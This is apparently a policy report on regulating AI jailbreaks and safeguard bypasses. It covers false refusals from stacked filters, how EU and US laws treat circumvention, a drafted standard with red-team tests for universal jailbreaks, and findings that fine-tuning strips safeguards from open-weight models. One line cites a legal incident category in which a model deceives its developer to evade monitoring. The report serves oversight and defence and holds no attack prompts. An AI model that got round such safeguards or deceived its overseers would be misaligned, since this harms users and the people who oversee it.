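A productive firm earns more in the second period if the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to produce less in the first period and appear unproductive. The planner can't commit in advance to ignoring what it learns. To get the firm to reveal that it is productive, the planner may have to offer more per unit of output in the first period than it would in a one-off deal. In the example above, next year's cost is worth 13.5 today, so any extra reward above 3.5 would make the improvement worthwhile. A government could provide this reward through procurement, by preferring products that beat the standard.

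*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) applies the same reasoning to environmental rules: when a regulator cannot commit to a standard, firms innovate strategically. Some firms may hold back innovation, but a developer far ahead of its rivals may welcome a tighter rule if complying would cost those rivals more.

Evidence on how much the ratchet effect matters in practice is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in labour-market experiments without competition, but competition nearly eliminated them. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer can't leave its regulator as easily as a worker can leave an employer who keeps raising the quota. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) analysed nine annual surveys of managers and rejected the ratchet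 effect hypothesis, because good results led to higher targets that managers nevertheless found easier to reach. This finding was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the theory.

The Clean Air Act commits EPA to waiting before a plant's breakthrough can raise the floor. When EPA works out the best-performing 12 percent of plants, it leaves out those that first reached the lowest achievable emission rate within 18 months before the rule was proposed or 30 months before it was final. An AI standard could similarly exclude results from a developer's newest model for its first six months.

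### When the ratchet turns too far

Developers usually answer a new jailbreak by blocking a little more, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5, and they have less reason to remove old filters. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, independently of the rest. Together, 20 filters would wrongly block 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 percent. The 52nd filter would take the total above 5 percent, even though each filter was approved at a rate of no more than 0.1 percent.

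A rule can also change faster than firms can follow it. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for American federal agencies, had planned to make new rules on vulnerabilities mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's revision, it moved the start to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. After that it will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules. FedRAMP had published the first draft in August 2025, so the content was no surprise, but companies working towards the old date lost half their remaining time. An AI developer that needs four months to train, test and deploy a classifier cannot keep up with requirements that change every three months.

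### Fair notice and private standards

CISA could start the compliance period within a day partly because it was giving orders to other parts of the government. Private companies have stronger rights. In 2012 the US Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's rulings against two television networks because the broadcasts came before the commission tightened its policy on brief indecency. US regulators must also normally publish a proposed change to a binding rule, consider comments, and wait at least 30 days before the change takes effect. An AI statute can authorise a regulator to add to the standard more quickly.

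A regulator that lacks expertise will be tempted to leave the details to a private standards body, but American federal rules allow an agency to adopt a private standard by reference only in a particular edition. A regulation could not simply require "the current version" of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, and the regulator would have to adopt each revision separately. Agencies often fail to do this, and some American workplace safety rules still refer to industry standards from the 1960s.

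The US Constitution also limits how much power a private body can have. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for the whole industry, partly because those producers would be regulating their own competitors. The same objection would arise if the Frontier Model Forum could change a severity scale at will and the scale had legal consequences for companies outside the Forum. In 2025 the Court upheld a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the public regulator kept the final say.

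A European case is closer to jailbreaks. The EU measures the tar and nicotine in cigarettes with methods written by ISO, an international standards body. The testing machine leaves open the tiny ventilation holes in the filter, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips, so they inhale more than the test records. A Dutch anti-smoking group challenged the rule, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that the EU may rely on such a standard. The court also held that the standard binds manufacturers with access to the text, but does not bind the public, because the EU had not published it in its Official Journal. A private body can therefore propose an AI standard, as long as a public regulator adopts each version and publishes it for free.

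### Brakes

Some standards can be tightened but never relaxed. American law forbids the Energy Department to weaken an efficiency standard for household appliances, and in 2004 a court used this provision to stop it from relaxing one for air conditioners. That makes sense for appliances, because nobody is trying to make efficient motors less efficient. But a safeguard can stop working once users learn to get around it, and a law that keeps it in force then imposes a burden with no benefit.

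An AI standard should cap total false refusals across all of a developer's safeguards. If a new requirement would push the total above the cap, the regulator has to postpone it, retire an older requirement, or explain in writing why preventing the harm justifies a higher cap. The developer should remeasure the total after every change.

Routine changes should come at most twice a year, with 90 days' notice. In an emergency the regulator could act within days, but could require only what a developer can do in that time, such as restricting a capability. Emergency requirements should expire after 90 days unless the regulator confirms them. This reverses the approach in copyright law, where the three-year exemptions lapse and the ban stays. Emergency safeguards against mass-casualty weapons should be an exception and stay in force until the regulator decides otherwise, because automatic expiry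 would reward developers for delaying the review.

The standard also needs a way to loosen a requirement before it expires. Developers, researchers and ordinary users should be able to apply, and the regulator should have to answer within 60 days. An applicant could show that a measure no longer stops anyone, that a better one has replaced it, or that users can get the same help from widely available tools without bypassing a safeguard. Developers will also use this procedure to try to remove safeguards that work but are expensive, so before agreeing, the regulator should have independent testers attack the product with and without the measure. The regulator should keep the measure if removing it makes the product noticeably easier to jailbreak.

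## What AI laws and codes now say about circumvention

Most current AI laws and codes are management-based, meaning they require a developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Few of them mention users who try to defeat safeguards. To compare them, suppose a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak that gets a leading chatbot to give usable help with chemical weapons, and nobody has been hurt yet.

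### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model err.

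This is a loose performance standard, since it sets a result but no number. The words "unauthorised third parties" may also exclude customers, because a customer who jailbreaks a product they pay for is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The list of attacks is not limited to attacks by such parties, so a court could still apply the standard to customers. A provider that learns its system falls short must correct it immediately, and can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

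Article 15 would rarely cover the test case, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. The article also doesn't apply yet, because the amendment that added the nudification ban postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 55 is more relevant. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model secure. Recital 115 adds that security should take account of "circumvention of safety measures". But an incident is serious only if it leads to harm, such as a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The chemical jailbreak would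 therefore raise doubts about whether the provider had mitigated the risk, but the provider would not have to report it.

### The EU code of practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance with Article 55 of the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its safety and security chapter appears to be the only instrument in this comparison that names jailbreaking. Signatories must take into account how they release a model and adopt safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. A developer that publishes its model's weights therefore has to consider people who retrain the model as well as people who write prompts to get around its safeguards.

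The code sets no maximum bypass rate or minimum jailbreak time for a "sufficiently" robust safeguard. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and explains its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A safeguard is robust enough if the remaining risk is acceptable on those terms. The developer therefore writes the first draft of the standard, but the AI Office can challenge the explanation, which gives the code more force than a plan that no official reads.

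The developer puts the explanation in a *Model Report*, which it sends to the AI Office when it releases the model. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The code's examples include serious incidents, near misses, material changes in the model's capabilities or use, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. The chemical jailbreak would almost certainly qualify if the developer had justified release by pointing to its safeguards. For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

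If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must reduce it by adding mitigations or by restricting or withdrawing the model. This amounts to a duty to repair a serious bypass, but with no fixed deadline. The developer only has to update the report within a reasonable time.

The code is stricter about reporting harm. A developer has two days to send a first report if its model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. None of these deadlines would apply to the chemical jailbreak until someone used it to hurt people.

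Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A provider that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and must show the Commission how it does so. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Three state laws

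California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two start in January 2027.

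Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews, before release, whether those mitigations are adequate. The Massachusetts toxics law, by contrast, did not require firms to follow the plans they wrote. But under SB 53, the developer still decides how demanding its framework is.

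California requires a report on a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured.
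4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list does not include jailbreaks. SB 53 does mention "circumventing oversight mechanisms", but by a frontier model rather than a user.

New York nearly went further than California. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. This requirement would probably have covered the chemical jailbreak. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, which is close to a duty of care. The amended Act instead follows California's template but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and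 Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

Illinois kept an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so it would catch a developer that promised to fix jailbreaks and didn't, but not one that never made the promise. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law encourages, but does not require, developers to match industry best practice in their disclosures. Reports are due within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

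California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The audits begin in 2028. New York's amended penalties are the same as Illinois's. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, and the bad publicity from a lawsuit may matter more.

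SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. If a developer publicly described its safeguards as robust while knowing that the chemical jailbreak still worked, this clause might support a case better than the duty to follow the framework. But the developer could comply by promising less, as in the state lawsuits against OpenAI.

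### Voluntary commitments to the White House

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models before release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework stems from an executive order of 2 June and measures whether models can carry out cyberattacks. These tests help the government learn what a model could do for an attacker, but a model's hacking ability reveals little about how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

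The government did not publish the terms, and accounts of them differ. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would give access at least 30 days before release. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) put it at up to 30 days, which could mean one day, and described the threshold for testing as classified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, but developers and the public need to know which models a standard covers and what it requires.

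The White House accord of 29 September is public and covers more. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
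3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

The accord is a management-based rule without a regulator. Its second and fourth layers include a promise to repair, which would presumably cover a serious jailbreak, but the accord sets no deadline and no penalty. President Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

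The companies have since agreed that each should form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The January standards will be the first real test of the accord. If a company publishes its standards and they include a minimum jailbreak time or a repair deadline, outsiders will be able to hold the company to them.

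### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would turn much of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee.

Large developers would have to publish a framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit, as in Illinois. But an official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organization* to judge whether the framework and mitigations are adequate and whether the developer follows them.

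The verifier would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. The chemical jailbreak could easily trigger such a report. The steps would be:

| Step | Latest day after the verifier's decision |
|---|---|
| The verifier reports to the government and the developer | 7 |
| The developer describes what it has done or intends to do | 14 |
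| The verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough | 21 |
| The developer sends its response and the opinion to the government | 28 |

The developer must describe its corrective action within a week of the report, but the bill sets no date by which the safeguard must work again. Regulations under the bill could set such a deadline, since they must cover the circumstances that make corrective action mandatory.

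The verifier would judge mitigation by whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Judge Hand's test but is much easier to pass. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits, an open jailbreak adds $10 million in expected catastrophic losses, and a repair that removes nearly all of that loss costs $500,000. Leaving the jailbreak open is careless under Hand's test, because the repair costs far less than the harm it prevents, but the model could still pass the bill's test because its total benefits far exceed the risk. A better definition would also require every precaution that costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

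Another definition in the bill is more useful. It excludes risks from information only if that information is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This would stop a developer from excusing its model's output on the grounds that another developer's chatbot gives similar information.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the catastrophe itself need not be close. A chatbot that anyone can jailbreak for help with chemical weapons might qualify. The Secretary could make the order depend on whether particular safeguards are in place, and so restrict one capability until the developer fixes its safeguards. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. Violating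 an order could cost $10 million a day.

The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and no other official could use other means to restrict a model on these grounds. If the bill had been law in June, the government could not have cited an imminent catastrophic risk to suspend Fable 5 through export controls.

For this report's purposes, the bill's worst flaw is how it handles incident reporting. Its list of critical safety incidents resembles California's and omits bypasses. Yet its section on state law bars states from imposing new duties to report incidents, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". Congress would therefore stop states from adding a requirement to report failed safeguards, but would not require those reports itself. Adding the quoted phrase to the federal list would fix this.

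### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identify three main differences between the draft and the FRONTIER Act.

First, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Second, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group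 Encode, the draft does not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Third, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

The court requirement is understandable coming from a company whose model the government had taken offline with little explanation. It would also protect developers from an official who overreacted to a minor jailbreak. But jailbreaks spread faster than courts decide cases, and under the ban on new standards, only Congress could tighten the standards over time. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, which helps only if someone can act on the report quickly.

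Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic has said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will revise that wording.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Form | Is a bypass itself a breach? | Duty to repair or report | Who sets the bar | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
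| AI Act, Article 15 | Loose performance standard | No, but it may show inadequate resilience | Correct a system that falls short; report serious harm | Regulators, courts and standards bodies | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of revenue |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Management-based | No, but it may show inadequate mitigation | Reassess and reduce unacceptable risk; report serious harm | Developer, with review by the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of revenue; restriction or recall |
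| California's SB 53 | Management-based | No | Whatever the framework promises; report listed incidents | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Management-based | No | As in California, with faster reports | Developer, with an outside audit in Illinois | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| August testing framework | Voluntary testing | No | None known | Government | None |
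| September accord | Voluntary, management-based | No | Fix identified problems | Developer | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Management-based, with emergency powers | No | Respond to the verifier; report listed incidents | Developer, verifier and government | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Management-based | Apparently not | Evaluators report imminent risk | Developer and evaluator, then a court | A court may block the model |

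These laws and codes rightly avoid making every bypass a breach, but they also leave out what should happen after a bypass. None sets a deadline for repairing a safeguard, and none has a measured limit like the pass rates in China's standard.

There has been little enforcement so far. Only SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models are both binding and in force, and neither seems to have led to a published fine. The strongest official response to a jailbreak so far, the suspension of Fable 5, relied on export controls, which contain no standard for safeguards.

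### Should developers write their own standard?

Supporters of management-based rules argue that nobody knows enough to write a fixed standard. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute, so that requirements can change as capabilities and best practices do. The bill's sponsors add that it spares smaller companies from one-size-fits-all mandates, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two systems supports King. A standard based on the weaker system would have set the minimum jailbreak time at 10 minutes and been obsolete six months later.

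The objection is that a developer who writes the framework also chooses how hard it will be to follow. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds that under OpenAI's proposed federal law, a developer would write the framework, report on it and decide what to redact. An annual audit would not solve this, because it would test compliance with the developer's own framework.

Penalties can make the problem worse by giving developers a reason to word their promises vaguely. Suppose one developer promises to restrict an affected capability within 48 hours of a credible report, and another promises to "respond appropriately". Each takes 12 days to deal with the same jailbreak. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first developer is ten days late and could owe $10 million, while the government would struggle to prove that the second had broken any promise.

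The remedy is to let developers choose their methods while the government sets the minimum result. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because the government could require every framework to contain a repair deadline and a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. This would keep the flexibility that King wants, since officials could revise the minimum each year without returning to Congress. It would also make the regulator a target for lobbying. Khan warns that an institution that updates its own standards can always be influenced by the most technically capable party, which will usually be a developer. Public consultation and the regulator's own technical staff would reduce that influence, though consultation slows the updates.

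Another risk is that Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, which Khan argues would leave neither operating. Hashim reads the FRONTIER Act as overriding SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the bill does not delay that override. Developers would not have to publish and follow a federal framework until a year after enactment, and the first verifications could come even later. If Hashim's reading is right, a developer in California could stop following its safety framework for a year without breaking either law. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

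## Drafting a standard: a worked example

The draft below covers one harm (help with serious cyberattacks) and one kind of product (an AI model that runs on its developer's servers). Every figure in italics is illustrative, and a regulator would need to test current products before choosing real figures.

### The clauses

> **1. Harm and users.** This standard applies to any developer that offers the public a hosted model which, without safeguards, could substantially help with a serious cyberattack. An attack is serious if it is likely to endanger life, interrupt an essential service or cause more than *$10 million* in damage. The developer shall withhold such help from all users, including those who reach the model through another company's product. It may give dual-use help to security professionals after verifying their identity and their permission to test the system concerned. A company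 that builds on the model shall not weaken its safeguards.

The exception for professionals is necessary because defenders do much of what attackers do. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into prohibited uses (e.g. ransomware), high-risk dual uses (e.g. writing exploits), low-risk dual uses (e.g. scanning public systems), and benign uses (e.g. fixing known flaws). A hired tester writes exploits as part of the job, so only the tester's identity and permission separate that work from a crime.

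> **2. Minimum measures.** The developer shall (a) check requests and replies for forbidden help, (b) slow down or suspend accounts that keep seeking it, (c) run an open channel for reporting bypasses, (d) be able to switch off an affected capability within *12 hours*, and (e) keep every safeguard on when supplying the model to other companies. Each measure lapses after *two years* unless the regulator finds that it still works.

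An inspector can check these measures quickly, and a developer who lacks one has no good excuse. The list leaves out identity checks for all users. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes them among a hypothetical developer's safeguards because they make it harder for a banned user to return. But they would reduce every honest user's privacy somewhat, so the draft requires identity checks only for people who want the extra access in clause 1.

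> **3. Resistance and false refusals.** Before release and every *six months* afterwards, *five* independent teams of qualified testers shall each spend *40 hours* looking for a universal jailbreak. They shall have the same access as an ordinary user and may change methods as they go. A jailbreak is universal if it obtains substantial help with at least *seven* of *ten* undisclosed tasks. No more than *one* team may find one. In the same configuration, the model's safeguards together shall refuse no more than *1 percent* of benign security requests and *20 percent* of low-risk dual-use requests.

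The limit is based on effort because attackers drop methods that fail. The caps on refusals stop a developer from meeting the standard by blocking security work in general.

Allowing one team to succeed makes the result depend less on luck. Suppose a team is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour and needs m hours on average. The chance that it finds nothing in 40 hours is e^(−40/m), and the chance that all five teams find nothing is e^(−200/m).

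| Average time a team needs | Chance of passing if no team may succeed | Chance of passing if one team may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 40 hours | 0.7 percent | 6 percent |
| 200 hours | 37 percent | 78 percent |
| 400 hours | 61 percent | 93 percent |

Under a strict rule, a safeguard that holds out for 200 hours on average would fail more often than it passed. The looser rule still fails nearly all weak safeguards. Clause 5 also requires the developer to repair whatever the one successful team found.

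It is unclear whether any current product would pass. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites over 1,700 hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's defences, whereas the UK AI Security Institute found one in GPT-5.5 in six hours. The systems and testers differed, so the regulator should try the test on several products, with the testers it plans to use, before it settles on 40 hours.

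The test also needs a definition of substantial help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a classifier-based defence, counts a reply as a success for the attacker if it scores at least half as high as the same model's reply without safeguards. This usefully excludes jailbreaks that damage the answer. But half of a very capable model's help may be more than an older model's full help, so the regulator should also set an absolute threshold.

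Account bans complicate the timing, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues solve this by leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have lost one, and adding for each ban the time a separate team needed to get a new account. If that takes two hours, ten bans would use up half of a team's 40 hours.

The tasks should include long ones in which the model works as an agent. According to CNAS, the UK institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the jailbreak to agentic work.

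> **4. Checks on the deployed product.** The developer shall disclose every condition it knows of that weakens a safeguard. Every *three months*, and after each major update, testers shall repeat part of the clause 3 test through ordinary accounts that the developer cannot identify. If the safeguards do worse than in the official test, by more than chance would explain, the developer is in breach unless it proves that the official test received no special treatment.

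Without this clause, a developer could pass with a product that nobody else gets to use.

> **5. Reporting and repair.** Within *24 hours* of receiving a credible report, the developer shall score the bypass's severity, comparing the model only with tools that give the same help without a bypass. It shall then meet the deadlines below, counted from the report. An independent clearinghouse shall issue a final score within *three days*. If the final score is higher, the stricter deadlines run from when that score is issued, or from the original report if the developer had no reasonable basis for the lower score. If a bypass later becomes more serious, the deadlines for the new level run from that moment, but no existing deadline is extended.

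| Severity | Restrict the capability and tell the regulator | Complete the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | *24 hours* | *14 days* |
| High | *48 hours* | *30 days* |
| Medium | *14 days* | *90 days* |
| Low | Include it in a *six-monthly* summary | No deadline |

> A repair is complete when an independent tester confirms that the technique and its close variants fail wherever the developer offers the model, and that the model still meets the limits on false refusals.

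Separate deadlines let the developer contain the danger quickly without rushing out a bad fix. Restricting the capability could mean limiting it to verified professionals. CNAS recommends a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak to cutting off the public, and this is one of the middle steps. The repair times are guesses. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for correcting a problem, but call that figure arbitrary. They also require the developer to forecast the risk a month ahead and act before it passes the limit.

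> **6. Remaining duty of care.** The developer shall take reasonable precautions against foreseeable bypasses that clauses 2 to 5 do not address, and bears the burden of proving that it did so. A bypass alone is not a breach. A user's circumvention is not a defence if the developer left open a technique that it knew about or that reasonable testing would have revealed.

This clause covers attacks that the drafters did not think of, without giving developers a reason to avoid looking for bypasses.

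> **7. Researchers.** Researchers are not liable for testing a safeguard in good faith if they obtain no more forbidden material than they need to prove the bypass, report it promptly, and publish only a general description, and only after the repair or *90 days*, whichever comes first. The developer shall restore a researcher's account within *five days* of the report. No agreement may stop a researcher from telling the regulator or another affected developer.

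Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues, though it would make that protection conditional. The draft lets the developer suspend a researcher's account at first, because the developer cannot tell a researcher from an attacker through monitoring until the report arrives. The limit on secrecy follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who accept that confidentiality agreements may cover full prompts and harmful outputs but want researchers to be free to warn governments and other developers. Developers can make similar promises before any law requires them. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, sets out when the company will treat security research as authorised.

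> **8. Review.** Every *six months*, the regulator shall review each figure in this standard, publish its evidence, and raise or lower the figure if the evidence supports it. Routine changes take effect after *90 days*. The standard lapses after *three years* unless the regulator renews it.

When a rule has an expiry date, someone has to ask whether it still works. A regulator with the power to lower a figure can drop a burden that no longer stops anyone.

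### An invented bypass

Suppose that Northgate, an imaginary developer, has passed its test and released its model. In March 2027 an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak.

| Time | What happens | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | The researcher reports a technique that obtains substantial help with eight of ten attack tasks. | The deadlines start, even if nobody at Northgate has read the report. |
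| Tuesday 2 March, 08:00 | Northgate scores it medium, because a rival's chatbot gives the same help once someone jailbreaks it. | Northgate has scored it in time, but clause 5 rules out that comparison. |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | The clearinghouse scores it high. | Northgate had no reasonable basis for its lower score, so its 48 hours ended on Wednesday at 09:00. |
| Thursday 4 March, 15:00 | Northgate limits the capability to verified professionals and tells the regulator. | Northgate is 30 hours late and in breach. |
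| Wednesday 10 March, 12:00 | Somebody posts the technique online, and its score rises to critical. | The repair is now due by 24 March instead of 31 March. |
| Friday 19 March | A new classifier stops the technique but raises refusals of benign requests to 1.4 percent. | The repair is incomplete, so the restriction stays. |
| Tuesday 23 March | A second version stops the technique and refuses 0.9 percent. The tester confirms the repair. | Northgate may lift the restriction. |
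| Wednesday 12 May | Testers with ordinary accounts find that the technique still works in another company's app, which uses an older version that Northgate never mentioned to the tester. | The repair was incomplete after all and is seven weeks overdue. Northgate is in breach again. |

Neither the jailbreak nor Northgate's faulty first repair broke the rule. If Northgate had scored the report honestly on Tuesday, it would still have had a day to restrict the capability. The first breach would be easy to prove, because it depends on three timestamps and a comparison that the clause forbids. The second would probably have gone unnoticed without the tests in clause 4.

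The timing also matters to victims. Suppose criminals had found the same technique independently and used it to break into a hospital. If they broke in on Tuesday, when Northgate was still within its deadline, the hospital's claim would depend on whether reasonable testing would have revealed the technique earlier. If they broke in on Thursday morning, the hospital could cite the missed deadline.

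### An age check on a companion chatbot

Now suppose the safeguard is an age check that keeps under-18s off a companion chatbot, which plays a friend or romantic partner. If one child gets past the check, that child may be harmed, but the harm would be far less than that from one successful attack on a hospital. The check also collects personal data from every adult who uses the product.

Testers could ask a panel of 14- and 15-year-olds, with their parents' consent, to try to get past the safeguard within an hour using any method they could easily find. The standard might require that no more than 10 percent succeed. It should count children rather than attempts, since children can retry. Forty hours of expert effort would be the wrong limit because few children will spend that long or have those skills.

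Tightening the check reduces privacy. Suppose a million people try to join, 100,000 of them children. A check that passes 10 percent of the children and wrongly rejects 3 percent of the adults lets in 10,000 children and turns away 27,000 adults. A stricter setting that passes 5 percent of the children but rejects 8 percent of the adults keeps out another 5,000 children and turns away another 45,000 adults. If those adults have to appeal with identity documents, the site collects nine more sets of documents for each extra child it keeps out. The standard should therefore cap wrongful rejections, offer a way to appeal without official ID, and require the site to delete the data as soon as it has a result.

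The other clauses can be looser. The operator could have 60 days to fix common bypasses and could report bypasses in a yearly summary. The duty of care matters more here than in the cyber standard, because some children will always get past the age check. The chatbot should respond safely to a user who seems to be a child or mentions self-harm, whatever the result of the check.

### A model that anyone can download

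Open-weight models need a larger change, because users can alter the model and developers cannot repair copies that users have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had over 3 million downloads a month.

#### How well built-in safeguards survive

Most safeguards on open-weight models hold up poorly when the models are modified. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against tampering. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one kind while keeping at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general ability. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 after the modification that weakened it most.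 These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but government tests of much larger models have found similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

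Developers' claims about durability need independent checks. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

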